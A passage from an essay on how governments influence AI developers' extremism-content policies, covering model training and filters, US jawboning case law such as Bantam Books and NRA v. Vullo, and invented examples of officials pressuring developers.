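# Government influence over what AI models may say about extremism, and the risks to civil liberties

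## How rules about extremism get into an AI model, and where the state comes in

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, set rules on what those models may write about terrorism and violent extremism. Governments take an interest in these rules because a chatbot could help someone plan an attack or produce propaganda. Sometimes a legislature passes a law, but much of the time officials make requests in a notice, a meeting or a speech. These requests can be ordinary public safety work. They can also let officials decide what people may read and write without passing a law that a court could strike down. Telling the two apart starts with understanding how a company's rule on extremism comes to shape what a model does, and at which points officials can apply pressure.

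"Extremism" has no agreed legal definition. OpenAI and Anthropic pair the term with violence in their rules, where it means roughly using or promoting violence for a political, religious or other ideological cause.

### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

A rule such as "do not promote terrorism" starts in a company's usage policy, the terms that bind whoever uses the product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid use of the company's services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". This gives OpenAI grounds to ban a user but does not change the model.

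So the company also writes instructions for the model itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of its public document on how its models should behave, ranks every instruction by authority. Root rules rank highest, and no customer can override them. System rules come next. Only OpenAI can set these, and it can vary them by product or by the user's age. The instructions of businesses that build on the model rank third, followed by those of ordinary users and then by guidelines that context can override. OpenAI put its rule on extremism at root level, so a business can change the model's tone but cannot make it write recruitment material for ISIS.

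Developers put the written rule into the model during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, and the developer can remove material from that text beforehand. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes this as a frequent practice and cites OpenAI's account of GPT-4, for which the company specifically reduced erotic content. The method is blunt for extremism, because a model trained without any jihadist propaganda would probably be bad at recognising it.

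Finer control comes afterwards, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If raters score a polite refusal above a recruitment leaflet, the model learns to refuse. Meta listed terrorism among the risks it wanted this training to reduce in its Llama 2 model.

The result is a tendency to follow the rules, which sometimes fails. OpenAI concedes in its 2025 specification that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (2025) attempts to measure, from outside the companies, how far developers' models depart from their specifications.

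Because training sometimes fails, developers also add filters called classifiers. These separate programs check what the user types and what the model writes, and can block an answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions "real-time safeguards" of this sort and adds that being blocked does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

The last group of measures targets the user. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the tools the company uses to scan conversations for signs of planned violence: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. They may dismiss the flag, close all of the user's accounts, or refer the case for deeper investigation. Users can appeal. If a conversation points to an "imminent and credible risk of harm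 to others", OpenAI notifies the police, a practice that drew government attention after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

A developer's model content policy consists of its rules and the training and filters that apply them. Outsiders see only some of it. OpenAI warns that its public specification may leave out details, and Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), who reviewed eight developers for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, had only limited information on training data and development. An official who wants a model to give fewer answers of a certain kind could therefore ask for a stricter classifier setting, which would require no change to any text the public can read.

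### What the rules forbid and what they leave open

Anthropic forbids users to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". It also forbids "material support" for organisations or individuals "associated with" any of these. The clause has no exception for news, history or research, but its verbs leave room for such work. A historian who asks how the Provisional IRA recruited is not inciting, facilitating or promoting anything. "Associated with" is looser, and the clause does not define it. A defence lawyer who drafts a brief for a terrorism suspect is surely not giving support to an associated individual, but readers have to infer that for themselves.

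OpenAI's 2025 specification was more explicit. It barred "content that praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence" and allowed critical or factual discussion in news reporting, historical analysis and education. In its examples, the model should give a factual account if a user asks about ISIS. If a user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join, the model should decline, then offer to explain how such pamphlets work and how families and teachers can counter them. The model could quote a 1930s leaflet calling Jews parasites only if it labelled the quotation as propaganda and explained the harm.

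A separate rule for researchers and content moderators allowed the model to translate, summarise or classify objectionable text that they pasted in, on the reasoning that someone who already has a text gains little from a translation. The model could not write new propaganda for them, even for a good cause.

In one example that is harder to defend, a user writes that he has been considering joining ISIS because it claims to defend traditions. OpenAI wanted the model to warn him about the group's crimes and the legal consequences, and to suggest that he talk to someone. Its example of a violation was an answer describing how people who join typically move through radicalisation, recruitment and travel. A student who asked for that description would presumably have been given it. The rule therefore depends on what the model infers about the person as well as on the content, and those inferences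 will sometimes be wrong.

In October 2026 OpenAI replaced that edition with one built around five values, including harm minimisation, and presented it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company's current statements keep the same basic division. In its April 2026 safety statement, OpenAI promises to allow neutral questions about violence asked for "factual, historical, educational, or preventive reasons", but to leave out operational detail.

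### How a refusal differs from a deleted post

Most of what courts and researchers know about state pressure on online speech comes from social media, where the typical result is a deleted post. The author may receive a notice and complain, readers may notice that the post is missing, and anyone who kept a copy can compare it with what remains online.

When a model refuses a request, the company has not removed any speaker, and only the user sees the refusal. The user cannot tell whether it came from a published rule, an overcautious filter, a quirk of training or a request from a government ministry. Nobody can restore the missing text, because the model never wrote it. A single change to the model also affects every user who asks a similar question.

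In a chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, the Princeton researchers Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro distinguish "hard" moderation, where the model refuses to answer, from "soft" moderation, where it answers but alters what the user wanted, for instance by arguing for a position when the user asked for arguments against it. On ordinary political questions, they found no hard moderation and a fair amount of soft moderation. Users can see a refusal, but they may never notice soft moderation if they don't know the subject.

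### Three kinds of output

Much confusion in this area comes from treating everything near terrorism as one thing. There are at least three.

Operational help gives someone the practical means to commit violence, such as telling a user which explosive to use against a particular railway station and how much of it. Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to give such help, or when a government wants it to refuse. Some borderline cases are odd, however. OpenAI's 2025 specification gives the example of a user who wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume. The model should refuse, although the formula, 4/3 × π × r³, is taught in schools. If another user asks for the volume of the same bomb without any sign of wanting to build it, the model should calculate it (about 4.19 cubic metres). The responses differ because OpenAI regards helping a user who has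 stated an intent to build the bomb as an implicit endorsement.

Unlawful incitement or support is speech that is itself a crime. For example, a user might ask a model for a message urging a crowd gathered outside a hostel for asylum seekers to burn the building down tonight.

Lawful but unwanted speech is speech that no valid law forbids but that officials or companies consider harmful. Suppose a student asks an AI model for the most persuasive essay it can write in defence of the African National Congress's decision to take up arms against apartheid in 1961. Governments called the ANC terrorists for decades afterwards. The essay would endorse political violence, but it would be lawful in nearly any democracy. The text of a rule against content that "praises" or "endorses" agendas that promote violence does not settle whether the essay would have been allowed. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest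 Model Spec* committed the company to the general principle of letting people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", which supports writing the essay.

A private company may decline to produce lawful speech, just as a newspaper may decline to print a letter. The problem arises when the company declines because the state wanted it to. Nearly all the civil liberties risk is in this third category. A government request about "extremist content" can cover all three categories without distinguishing them.

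### Two legal yardsticks

In the United States, the First Amendment restrains government but leaves private companies free to set their own rules. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for speeches at a rally and held that the state may punish advocacy of violence only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. The message to the crowd outside the hostel meets this test for incitement, while the ANC essay falls far short of it. A pamphlet urging readers to join ISIS some day probably would not meet the imminence requirement, but its author could still be guilty of providing material support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld the ban on such support even when it consists of advice or training, provided that the speaker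 coordinates with the group or works under its direction. Detailed instructions for crime can also lose protection when the person who supplies them means to assist the crime.

Outside the United States, the usual standard is human rights law, chiefly Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). A state may restrict expression if the restriction passes a four-part test. Legality requires a law that the public can consult and that is precise enough for people to foresee what it forbids. The restriction must also pursue a legitimate aim listed in the treaty, such as national security or the rights of others. It must be necessary, which the European Court of Human Rights interprets as answering a pressing social need, and it must be proportionate, going no further than that need demands. This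 test allows states to restrict more speech than *Brandenburg* does. Britain, for example, makes it a crime to encourage terrorism indirectly by glorifying it, even if no violence is imminent. But informal pressure is hard to reconcile with the legality requirement. If a company's compliance with a request made in an unrecorded phone call counts as a restriction by the state, it is hard to say which public law authorised it.

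### Whether model output is protected speech

Americans also dispute whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her teenage son, who had been talking to it, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. A federal district court in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled.

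Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, that the court got this badly wrong. The main argument rests on the listener's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The right at stake was the reader's, so in Barthold's view it should not matter that a chatbot's answer has no human author. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a recent case on social media, the Supreme Court treated editorial control over a platform's content as expression, and Barthold argues that a company's choice of training data, training objectives and guardrails is expression too.

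The argument from editorial control is weakened by the fact that an AI developer sets a model's general tendencies but never sees most of its answers, whereas a newspaper editor reads an article before it runs. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this kind of doubt about whether protection requires a human being to make an expressive choice, and the Florida court relied on it. Barthold rejects that requirement as wrong in law and unworkable in practice. The listener's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether a human made such a choice.

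In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a city could not hold a bookseller liable for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. This is known as collateral censorship, in which an intermediary suppresses too much speech because it bears the risk of that speech but gains little from it. An AI developer facing vague duties about extremism has the same incentive, and it loses almost nothing by refusing the student's essay.

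If model output does not count as speech, a legislature can dictate what chatbots write about extremism, and officials have less need for informal pressure. Human rights law largely avoids this problem because both treaties expressly protect the right to receive information as well as to impart it.

### The ladder of state influence

Officials can influence a developer's policy on what its model may produce in several ways, listed here from most to least formal. A method is more formal the more tightly a legal rule binds the company on that content. A less formal method can still have more force, as when a large contract matters more to a company than a small fine.

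1. Statute. A legislature forbids or requires something in general terms, after a public debate, and those affected can challenge the law in court.
2. Court or agency order. An authority applies a statute to a particular case. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online, a national authority can order a company that hosts users' posts to take an item down within one hour. A chatbot's answer to a single user fits this scheme poorly, since nobody has posted it.
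3. Referral. A state body sends a notice asking the company to review content under the company's own rules. No legal order stands behind it, and the company may say no.
4. Private request. An official calls, writes or raises the matter in a meeting. The request may concern one answer or the rule itself, and the public usually has no record of it.
5. Public threat. A minister or legislator announces that the company will face an investigation or new regulation unless it changes course.
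6. Purchasing conditions. The state, as a customer, makes a contract depend on how the model behaves. Terms can also loosen: Anthropic may tailor its use restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners, with national security among its examples.
7. Funding and joint testing. A state body pays for research or tests models alongside the developer. Nobody need ask for any text to disappear, yet whoever designs the test helps to decide which answers count as failures.

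Jawboning is the usual name for informal pressure on a private company to do what officials cannot or do not want to order by law. It mainly takes the form of requests and threats, though officials can also use contracts. Some of it is argument or information, which officials are free to offer. It becomes coercion when officials threaten harm or withhold a benefit to make a company comply. When a private company's suppression of speech originates with the state, this is called censorship by proxy.

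Developers' published rules offer only partial protection against government influence. In its 2025 specification, OpenAI promised to be open when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour to local laws, especially where human rights are at stake, but that promise does not cover private government requests, which are not laws. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". This does limit what a censor can do with Claude, but the rule applies to users and does not address a government that asks Anthropic to change what Claude itself will write.

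## When persuasion becomes coercion: the American case law

Officials may try to persuade a company, but they cross into coercion when they make something the government controls, such as a prosecution, a licence or a grant, depend on what the company decides. In testimony to a Senate committee in October 2025, Volokh (2025), a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gave the example of a national security official who warns a newspaper that a story will get intelligence sources killed. This is persuasion, because the official is not threatening to cause the deaths. If the official also mentioned that the newspaper's owner has a merger awaiting government approval, the editor would hear a threat to block the merger.

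Officials sometimes pressure companies openly. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, said of the companies that aired the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC then suspended the show. More often an official sends a polite letter, and the company has to guess what will happen if it refuses. American judges have been deciding such cases for more than sixty years, and they have disagreed about how much pressure is illegal.

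### The Rhode Island commission

In the 1950s many Americans blamed juvenile crime on comics, paperbacks and films. The Supreme Court had defined obscenity narrowly, so officials could seldom ban these works outright. Genevieve Lakier's *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) describes how police, prosecutors and state commissions pressured shops and cinemas instead, usually with success.

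In 1956, Rhode Island's legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago*, the commission's first members included a priest, a minister, a rabbi and a retired librarian, and a hardware store owner chaired it. The commission could educate the public, investigate and recommend prosecutions, but it could not ban a book or charge anyone with a crime.

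So when a majority of its members judged a title "objectionable" for readers under eighteen, the commission sent distributors a notice thanking them for their cooperation in removing it and telling them that the police also had the list of objectionable titles. In early letters, the commission added that the attorney general "will act for us in case of non-compliance". It later softened this, writing that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity of our recommending prosecution". After a notice arrived, a police officer would visit the distributor to find out what he had done about it.

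The commission listed 106 books and magazines, including the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*. Its criteria extended well beyond obscenity: a magazine could violate them by ridiculing marriage or constantly demeaning police officials. Rhode Island's attorney general later conceded that several listed titles were not legally obscene. The list concerned only minors, but distributors withdrew the titles altogether, so adults lost access to them too. In 1960 the commission told the governor that it was largely responsible for the "new look" on the state's newsstands.

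Bantam Books and three other publishers sued, and a trial judge ruled for them. The Rhode Island Supreme Court reversed the main part of that ruling. It reasoned that the commission could not give orders, and that distributors were free to ignore its letters and had nothing to fear from prosecution if the books were not obscene.

This described the distributor's legal rights correctly but badly misjudged how the book trade works. A criminal charge of selling obscenity to children can ruin a shop even if the jury acquits, and hardly any bookseller will risk that for one title.

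In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court sided with the publishers. Justice William Brennan agreed that a distributor who refused to cooperate would have broken no law, but wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The commission had phrased its notices almost as orders, and distributors had complied by withdrawing the books. Brennan concluded that the commission had set out to suppress the publications and had done so without any judge deciding whether they were obscene. The Court did not decide which titles were obscene. It found the scheme unlawful because it was bound to suppress protected books along with unprotected ones.

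Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that distributors could always defend their books in court and that having to do so was "one of the painful obligations of citizenship".

Brennan still allowed officials to talk informally to a distributor if they do so "genuinely" to help it comply with a valid law and avoid prosecution. Under that standard, a prosecutor could explain the ban on material support for terrorism to an AI developer, provided the prosecutor is really just explaining the law.

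### Two tests for the same letter

The Supreme Court did not return to the subject for six decades, and lower courts drew two tests from *Bantam Books*. Judges who apply the test Lakier calls intent-focused ask whether the official was trying to suppress speech through a threat that the recipient could recognise. Judges who apply the other, which can be called the force test, also want proof that the pressure was strong enough to overwhelm the company, or at least to make refusal unreasonable. The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, do not bind one another, so both tests remained in use.

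In *R.C. Maxwell Co. v. New Hope* (1984), the Third Circuit found no coercion when a Pennsylvania borough asked a bank to remove some billboards from its land and mentioned that it might otherwise resort to "legal procedures". The bank, which planned to develop the site, ended the billboard company's lease. Its manager testified that the bank wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". The judges reasoned that Rhode Island's commission had threatened criminal charges and police officers had followed up its letters, whereas the borough could threaten only proceedings under a zoning ordinance that nobody had drafted yet.

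In *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003), the borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company about an anti-gay message that a church had paid for. He called the message intolerant, observed that the company derived "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards in the borough, and asked it to contact his legal counsel. Although he had no direct power over billboards, a federal appeals court in New York let the case go ahead because a jury could find an implicit threat in the letter. On these facts, the bank in Pennsylvania had at least as much to fear as the company on Staten Island, but the two courts applied different tests.

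*Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015) is the best-known application of the intent test to an online business. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of the Illinois county that includes Chicago, wanted to cut off payments for sex-related advertisements on the classified site Backpage. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard, citing the federal money-laundering statute and telling them to "immediately cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards to buy advertisements there. A strategy memo by a member of his staff had proposed threatening the companies with "reminders" of their own legal exposure. Staff then telephoned to say that Dart was about to hold a press conference, and that its tone would "change considerably" if the company cut its ties first. Employees at one of the companies thought this looked a lot like blackmail. Both companies stopped doing business with Backpage.

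The Seventh Circuit ruled against Dart even though he had no power to bring the federal charges he hinted at, and executives at the card companies denied that he had coerced them. The court wrote that companies don't like a law enforcement official threatening to "sic the feds on them", "even if the threat may be empty". It added that a threat would be unlawful even if the victim ignored it.

The strictest form of the force test comes from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a Supreme Court case about nursing homes. The Court held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it has coerced the decision, or encouraged it so heavily that the law treats the choice as the state's own. A federal judge applied this to National Public Radio in 1997. Members of Congress had allegedly threatened the network's funding unless it dropped commentaries by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a prisoner on death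 row for killing a policeman, and the network dropped them. The judge dismissed Abu-Jamal's suit. Congress supplied only a small part of NPR's money, so NPR could have refused. Under this approach, it did not matter whether the threat was why NPR dropped the commentaries.

Lakier's example of the strict wording comes from *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit described government influence that can "overwhelm the private party and essentially compel the party to act". California's elections office had flagged to Twitter a post in which the commentator Rogan O'Handley alleged election fraud. The court found that the office had made a request without a threat, and that Twitter had applied its own rules. The case illustrates the disagreement poorly because an official who makes no threat wins under either test.

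*Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), from the same court, concerned a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Amazon. She complained that the company was promoting a book of COVID-19 misinformation and suggested that this might have legal consequences. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Warren, reasoning that she was only one legislator and far from "the relevant levers of power". The judges thought it would have been unreasonable for Amazon to believe that a single senator could use the state's coercive power against it. A judge using the intent test would have paid more attention to what Warren was trying to achieve by mentioning legal consequences.

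The court in *Kennedy* weighed four factors that several circuits use: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. No factor is decisive by itself. Warren's tone was sharp, but she had no authority over Amazon, and the court saw no sign that Amazon had felt threatened.

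Volokh quotes at length from *Missouri v. Biden* (2023), which reached the opposite result. In that case, the Fifth Circuit considered the Biden administration's efforts to have social media companies remove posts about the pandemic and other subjects. Officials had asked for removals "ASAP" and had talked of legal reforms and enforcement if the companies did not comply. The White House directs the agencies that regulate the companies, and the companies had changed their behaviour. The Supreme Court later threw the case out, under the name *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so the Fifth Circuit's analysis is no longer binding.

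The recipient's own account is the least reliable of these factors. Visa and Mastercard denied that Dart had coerced them. In a 1976 case about an FCC campaign for more wholesome early-evening television, network executives testified that the decision was theirs alone, but the judge did not believe them. A company that still has to deal with its regulator has a strong reason to call its decision voluntary, and an AI developer that hopes for government contracts would presumably do the same.

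### NRA v. Vullo

In 2024 the Supreme Court finally took up informal censorship again. The case was between the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun rights group, and Maria Vullo, who supervised banks and insurers as head of New York's Department of Financial Services. The Second Circuit's later ruling in the same dispute, *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), details the NRA's allegations.

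In October 2017 Vullo's department began to investigate Carry Guard, an insurance programme that the NRA endorsed. It covered gun owners in New York even for some intentional and criminally negligent shootings, and the NRA has since conceded that the programmes under investigation were illegal. In February 2018 a gunman killed seventeen people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Vullo then allegedly met executives of Lloyd's of London, discussed technical violations in their market, and made clear that Lloyd's could avoid liability for them if it helped her department's campaign against gun groups.

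In April she also published guidance letters encouraging every bank and insurer she regulated to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Governor Andrew Cuomo tweeted the next day that the NRA was "an extremist organization" and urged companies to revisit their ties to it. Within weeks Lloyd's and two other firms cut back their business with the NRA, and the NRA alleged that several banks had withdrawn bids to work with it.

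The appeals court threw the case out in 2022. It found Vullo's language even-handed and saw her dealings with the insurers as ordinary enforcement. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". To state a claim, a plaintiff must plausibly allege that the official's conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" and that the official meant it to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech.

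Several things that had helped officials in earlier cases did not help Vullo. The insurers had broken the law, but she could not enforce it to silence the NRA. She had offered leniency, but the Court saw no constitutional difference between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way". Her letters were mild, but the Court considered them alongside the private meeting and her considerable powers over the recipients. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo*, the Court also said that Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA", but she could not threaten enforcement to suppress its advocacy.

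The NRA won on the principle but lost its case in July 2025, when the Second Circuit dismissed its remaining claims because Vullo had qualified immunity. This protects officials from damages unless earlier decisions had made it clear to every reasonable official that their conduct was unlawful. In each precedent the judges reviewed, an official had pressured either a speaker or a conduit for speech, such as a book distributor or a billboard company. Vullo had pressured insurers, who do not express anything by underwriting a policy, and no case before 2018 had clearly forbidden such pressure. In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

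An official who pressured an AI developer to change what its model writes would find this defence harder to use. The developer's product is text, so the developer resembles the book distributor much more than Lloyd's. This assumes a court would treat a model's answers as speech, which the Florida judge in *Garcia* was not ready to do.

### How far Vullo reaches

Lakier thinks *Vullo* settled the dispute between the two tests in favour of intent. The argument begins with Sotomayor's statement that officials may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. The First Amendment would do little if an official who may not ban a book could get rid of it with a phone call, so courts must prevent such evasion. An official can evade the Constitution with a threat of prosecution, a milder threat or a promised favour, so the form and size of the pressure should not matter. Whether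 the company gives in should not matter either, because the official has attempted the same thing. A good cause should not excuse the attempt under this rule, which Lakier calls "categorical".

There is also a practical case for such a rule. Phone calls leave little trace, and a judge who has to decide years later how much pressure a call applied will often get it wrong. Businesses that carry other people's speech also give in easily. In 1971 the FCC published a notice about songs that glorified drug use, and its staff followed up with a list of twenty-two titles. Radio stations across the country dropped the songs, and some stopped playing everything by artists they thought the FCC might dislike. By contrast, the steel companies that President Kennedy pressed to hold down prices in 1962 raised them again within a year, because obeying cost them money.

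Commentators disagree about how much the Court decided in *Vullo*. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stressed that the case arose from a dismissal, so the justices had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true. The law professor Derek Bambauer, whose reading Lakier disputes, complained that the Court had decided the case on procedural grounds when commentators had hoped for a framework. Sotomayor presented the ruling as a restatement of settled law and did not expressly reject the lower-court decisions that had applied the force test. Lakier admits that judges could confine *Vullo* to its facts, as some did with *Bantam Books*.

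But they would struggle to keep the strictest version of the force test, which counts pressure as coercion only if the company had no real choice. Lloyd's and the other insurers had the money and lawyers to fight Vullo, so under that test the NRA should have lost, yet all nine justices thought it had stated a claim.

The rest of Lakier's reading is less secure. The insurers gave in, so the Court did not need to rule on failed attempts at coercion, although Sotomayor wrote that the recipient's reaction is only one of several "helpful guideposts". Lakier still has the better argument, because it would be odd if a company's resistance made an official's threat lawful.

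Promised benefits are a harder problem. Vullo offered to overlook violations, and that offer contained a threat because a company that refused could expect to be penalized for them. Offering a government contract that a company has no claim to is different, because refusing leaves the company no worse off. Lakier argues that threats to cut federal funding now plainly count as coercion, and law firms that President Trump targeted have won in district courts on similar arguments, though the government has appealed. But taking away money that someone already receives is closer to what Vullo did than offering a new contract is.

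An official's power still matters to the analysis. Under the Court's test in *Vullo*, the recipient must reasonably have understood a threat, and Sotomayor observed that people feel less free to disregard an official with greater and more direct authority. A demand from someone with no power is therefore unlikely to qualify, however much that person wants to suppress speech. Power is best treated as evidence that a threat was made, and a plaintiff does not have to prove any minimum amount of it.

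Lakier also reads both Supreme Court cases to mean that it does not matter whether the targeted speech is protected. That reading needs care when applied to extremism. If a valid statute forbids a company to supply bomb-making instructions to someone who plans to use them, an official who threatens to enforce it is not evading anything. The same official would face a First Amendment problem for threatening an unrelated tax investigation, or for sending a list that mixed bomb recipes with the student's essay in defence of the ANC. Rhode Island's commission also sent a list that mixed protected and unprotected publications.

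### The case for letting officials speak

If courts see a threat in everything powerful officials write, officials will stop writing. Vullo told the Supreme Court that a ruling for the NRA would "wreak havoc at all levels of government". Daphne Keller, a specialist in the regulation of online platforms whom Lakier quotes, argues that officials should be free even to yell at social media companies. Voters elect politicians to pursue the policies they campaigned on, and Keller thinks it would be "perverse and undemocratic" if politicians could no longer argue for those policies once in office. A politician who ran on keeping terrorist propaganda away from teenagers has the right to tell an AI developer that its chatbot is doing a bad job.

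Volokh, who was one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, agrees that much persuasion is lawful and gave the Senate committee several examples. In *Hammerhead Enterprises v. Brezenoff* (1983), the head of New York City's welfare agency wrote to department stores asking them not to sell a board game that mocked people on benefits, and said their cooperation would be "a genuine public service". The court saw a sincere request and no threat. Volokh wonders how the case might have looked if a sheriff had sent the letter.

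*Penthouse International v. Meese* (1991) is more troubling. A federal commission on pornography wrote to 7-Eleven and other retailers on Justice Department letterhead. The commission said a witness had accused them of selling pornography, invited them to respond before it named distributors in its report, and warned that it would take silence as agreement. Retailers promptly dropped *Playboy* and *Penthouse*. The appeals court found no coercion, reasoning that officials would be "virtually immobilized" if they could not criticise a publication.

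That is a good defence of criticism, but it fits the facts of *Penthouse* badly, because the commission could have criticised 7-Eleven without writing to it. Lakier would let officials criticise a company as harshly as defamation law allows, but would not let them offer silence in exchange for compliance. On this view, a minister may give a furious speech about a chatbot that "radicalises children", but may not ring the developer the night before and offer to cancel the speech if the model stops discussing a certain group. The call is gentler than the speech, but it is the unlawful act because the public can rebut the speech and never hears about the change the call secures. Courts have not gone this far. Even in *Backpage*, the judges based their decision on the hint of criminal liability, not on the press conference.

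Officials also know things that companies don't. The legal scholar Ashutosh Bhagwat imagined the FBI telling a platform that one of its accounts is a front for ISIS and successfully urging it to close the account. He argued that the FBI would have violated the First Amendment under one part of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Missouri v. Biden*. The court held that "significant encouragement" could be enough for a violation even without coercion, and applied this rule to health officials who advised platforms on what counted as misinformation. Lakier also rejects that rule. Under the intent test as Lakier understands it, the FBI's request is lawful because the FBI has attached no penalty to a refusal.

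Volokh has more sympathy for the Fifth Circuit. The police may use incriminating papers that your roommate finds on his own, but if they ask him to go through your desk, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches may apply even though nobody forced him. By analogy, an occasional request to take down speech might be harmless while a standing programme of such requests is not. Volokh concedes that the analogy is imperfect. It also goes further than he wants, because it would cover even a single request to the roommate, and Volokh does not want to forbid a single request to a newspaper.

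An official who only wants to inform can make that clear. Lakier suggests that the official explain why the content seems unlawful, cite the statute and say what powers the agency does and doesn't have. Rhode Island's commission gave distributors no reasons. A disclaimer helps only if it addresses what the company is afraid of. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told platforms that it would take no action against them whatever they did with its reports. Volokh points out that CISA had no regulatory power over the platforms, and that they were more likely to worry about an antitrust suit from another part of the government. He borrows a rule from labour law, under which judges assessing an employer's remarks about unions must remember that employees depend on the employer and pick up hints that an outsider would miss.

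All this will make some officials more guarded, and companies will sometimes miss a warning they would have wanted. Lakier accepts that drawback. The tradeoff seems reasonable for extremist content in particular, because an agency sincerely concerned about a real danger can nearly always put its reasons in writing.

### Three requests to an AI developer

The following requests are invented. In the first, an analyst at a homeland security agency emails a developer twelve prompts that users have used to get its model to write recruitment posts for ISIS. The analyst explains why the posts seem likely to work on teenagers and suggests a stricter filter. The analyst ends by saying that the decision is the company's and that no part of the government will treat it differently as a result. This is persuasion under both tests, because the analyst has given information and attached no consequences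 to the company's answer. The request could be a problem only under the Fifth Circuit's idea of significant encouragement, and then mainly if the emails became routine and the agency started to help write the developer's model content policy.

In the second, the chair of a Senate committee writes privately to the developer's chief executive. The senator writes that the model should stop producing essays that defend armed struggle, "whether by the ANC or anyone else", and that the committee will decide next month whether AI companies keep the liability protection in a pending bill. The developer ignores the letter.

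Under the intent test this is an unlawful attempt. The senator has stated a rule, aimed it at lawful but unwanted speech and tied it to a consequence, and a chair who controls the committee's agenda can make that consequence fairly likely. The developer's courage changes nothing. Under the force test the senator wins easily. One legislator cannot pass a bill, as the Ninth Circuit might have pointed out, and the developer has just shown that it was able to refuse. (A suit could fail for another reason, since the Constitution gives members of Congress immunity for legitimate legislative acts. Lakier argues that this does not cover everything they say.)

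In the third request, an official handling a large software purchase tells the developer by telephone that its bid would look stronger if its public chatbot stopped giving sympathetic accounts of militant animal rights groups. The contract would add about one per cent to the developer's revenue. The developer makes the change and tells no one.

The official's demand concerns what the general public can read. If the official had asked only that the version sold to the government leave out such accounts, the government would have been a customer describing what it wants to buy. On Lakier's reading, the demand is unlawful because the official used a promised benefit to suppress speech that the government could not have banned. A judge who reads *Vullo* narrowly might reply that nobody threatened anything. Under the force test, the answer depends on how much of the company's revenue comes from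 the contract. A company can give up one per cent of its revenue, just as NPR could supposedly have managed without its federal money. If the contract were worth sixty per cent, the same phone call might count as coercion.

That result is a good reason to prefer the intent test. The force test lets officials put more pressure on richer developers, but the richest developers tend to have the most users, and those users lose the answers. A weakness of the intent test is that a court must determine what an official said and meant in a phone call that neither side wants to describe.

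## Proving that the state was behind a company's decision

Even if someone describes the phone call, the person suing must still connect it to something that happened to them. The court may know which official rang the developer, what the official wanted and what would supposedly happen if the developer refused, but companies usually have their own reasons for their decisions. For example, a developer's rules might already forbid praise of violent movements, and its business customers might hate controversy. An official asks the developer to stop its model from writing sympathetic essays about armed struggle, and three months later a new version refuses to write one. The official may have caused the refusal, but the developer may have planned the change anyway or made it to please its customers.

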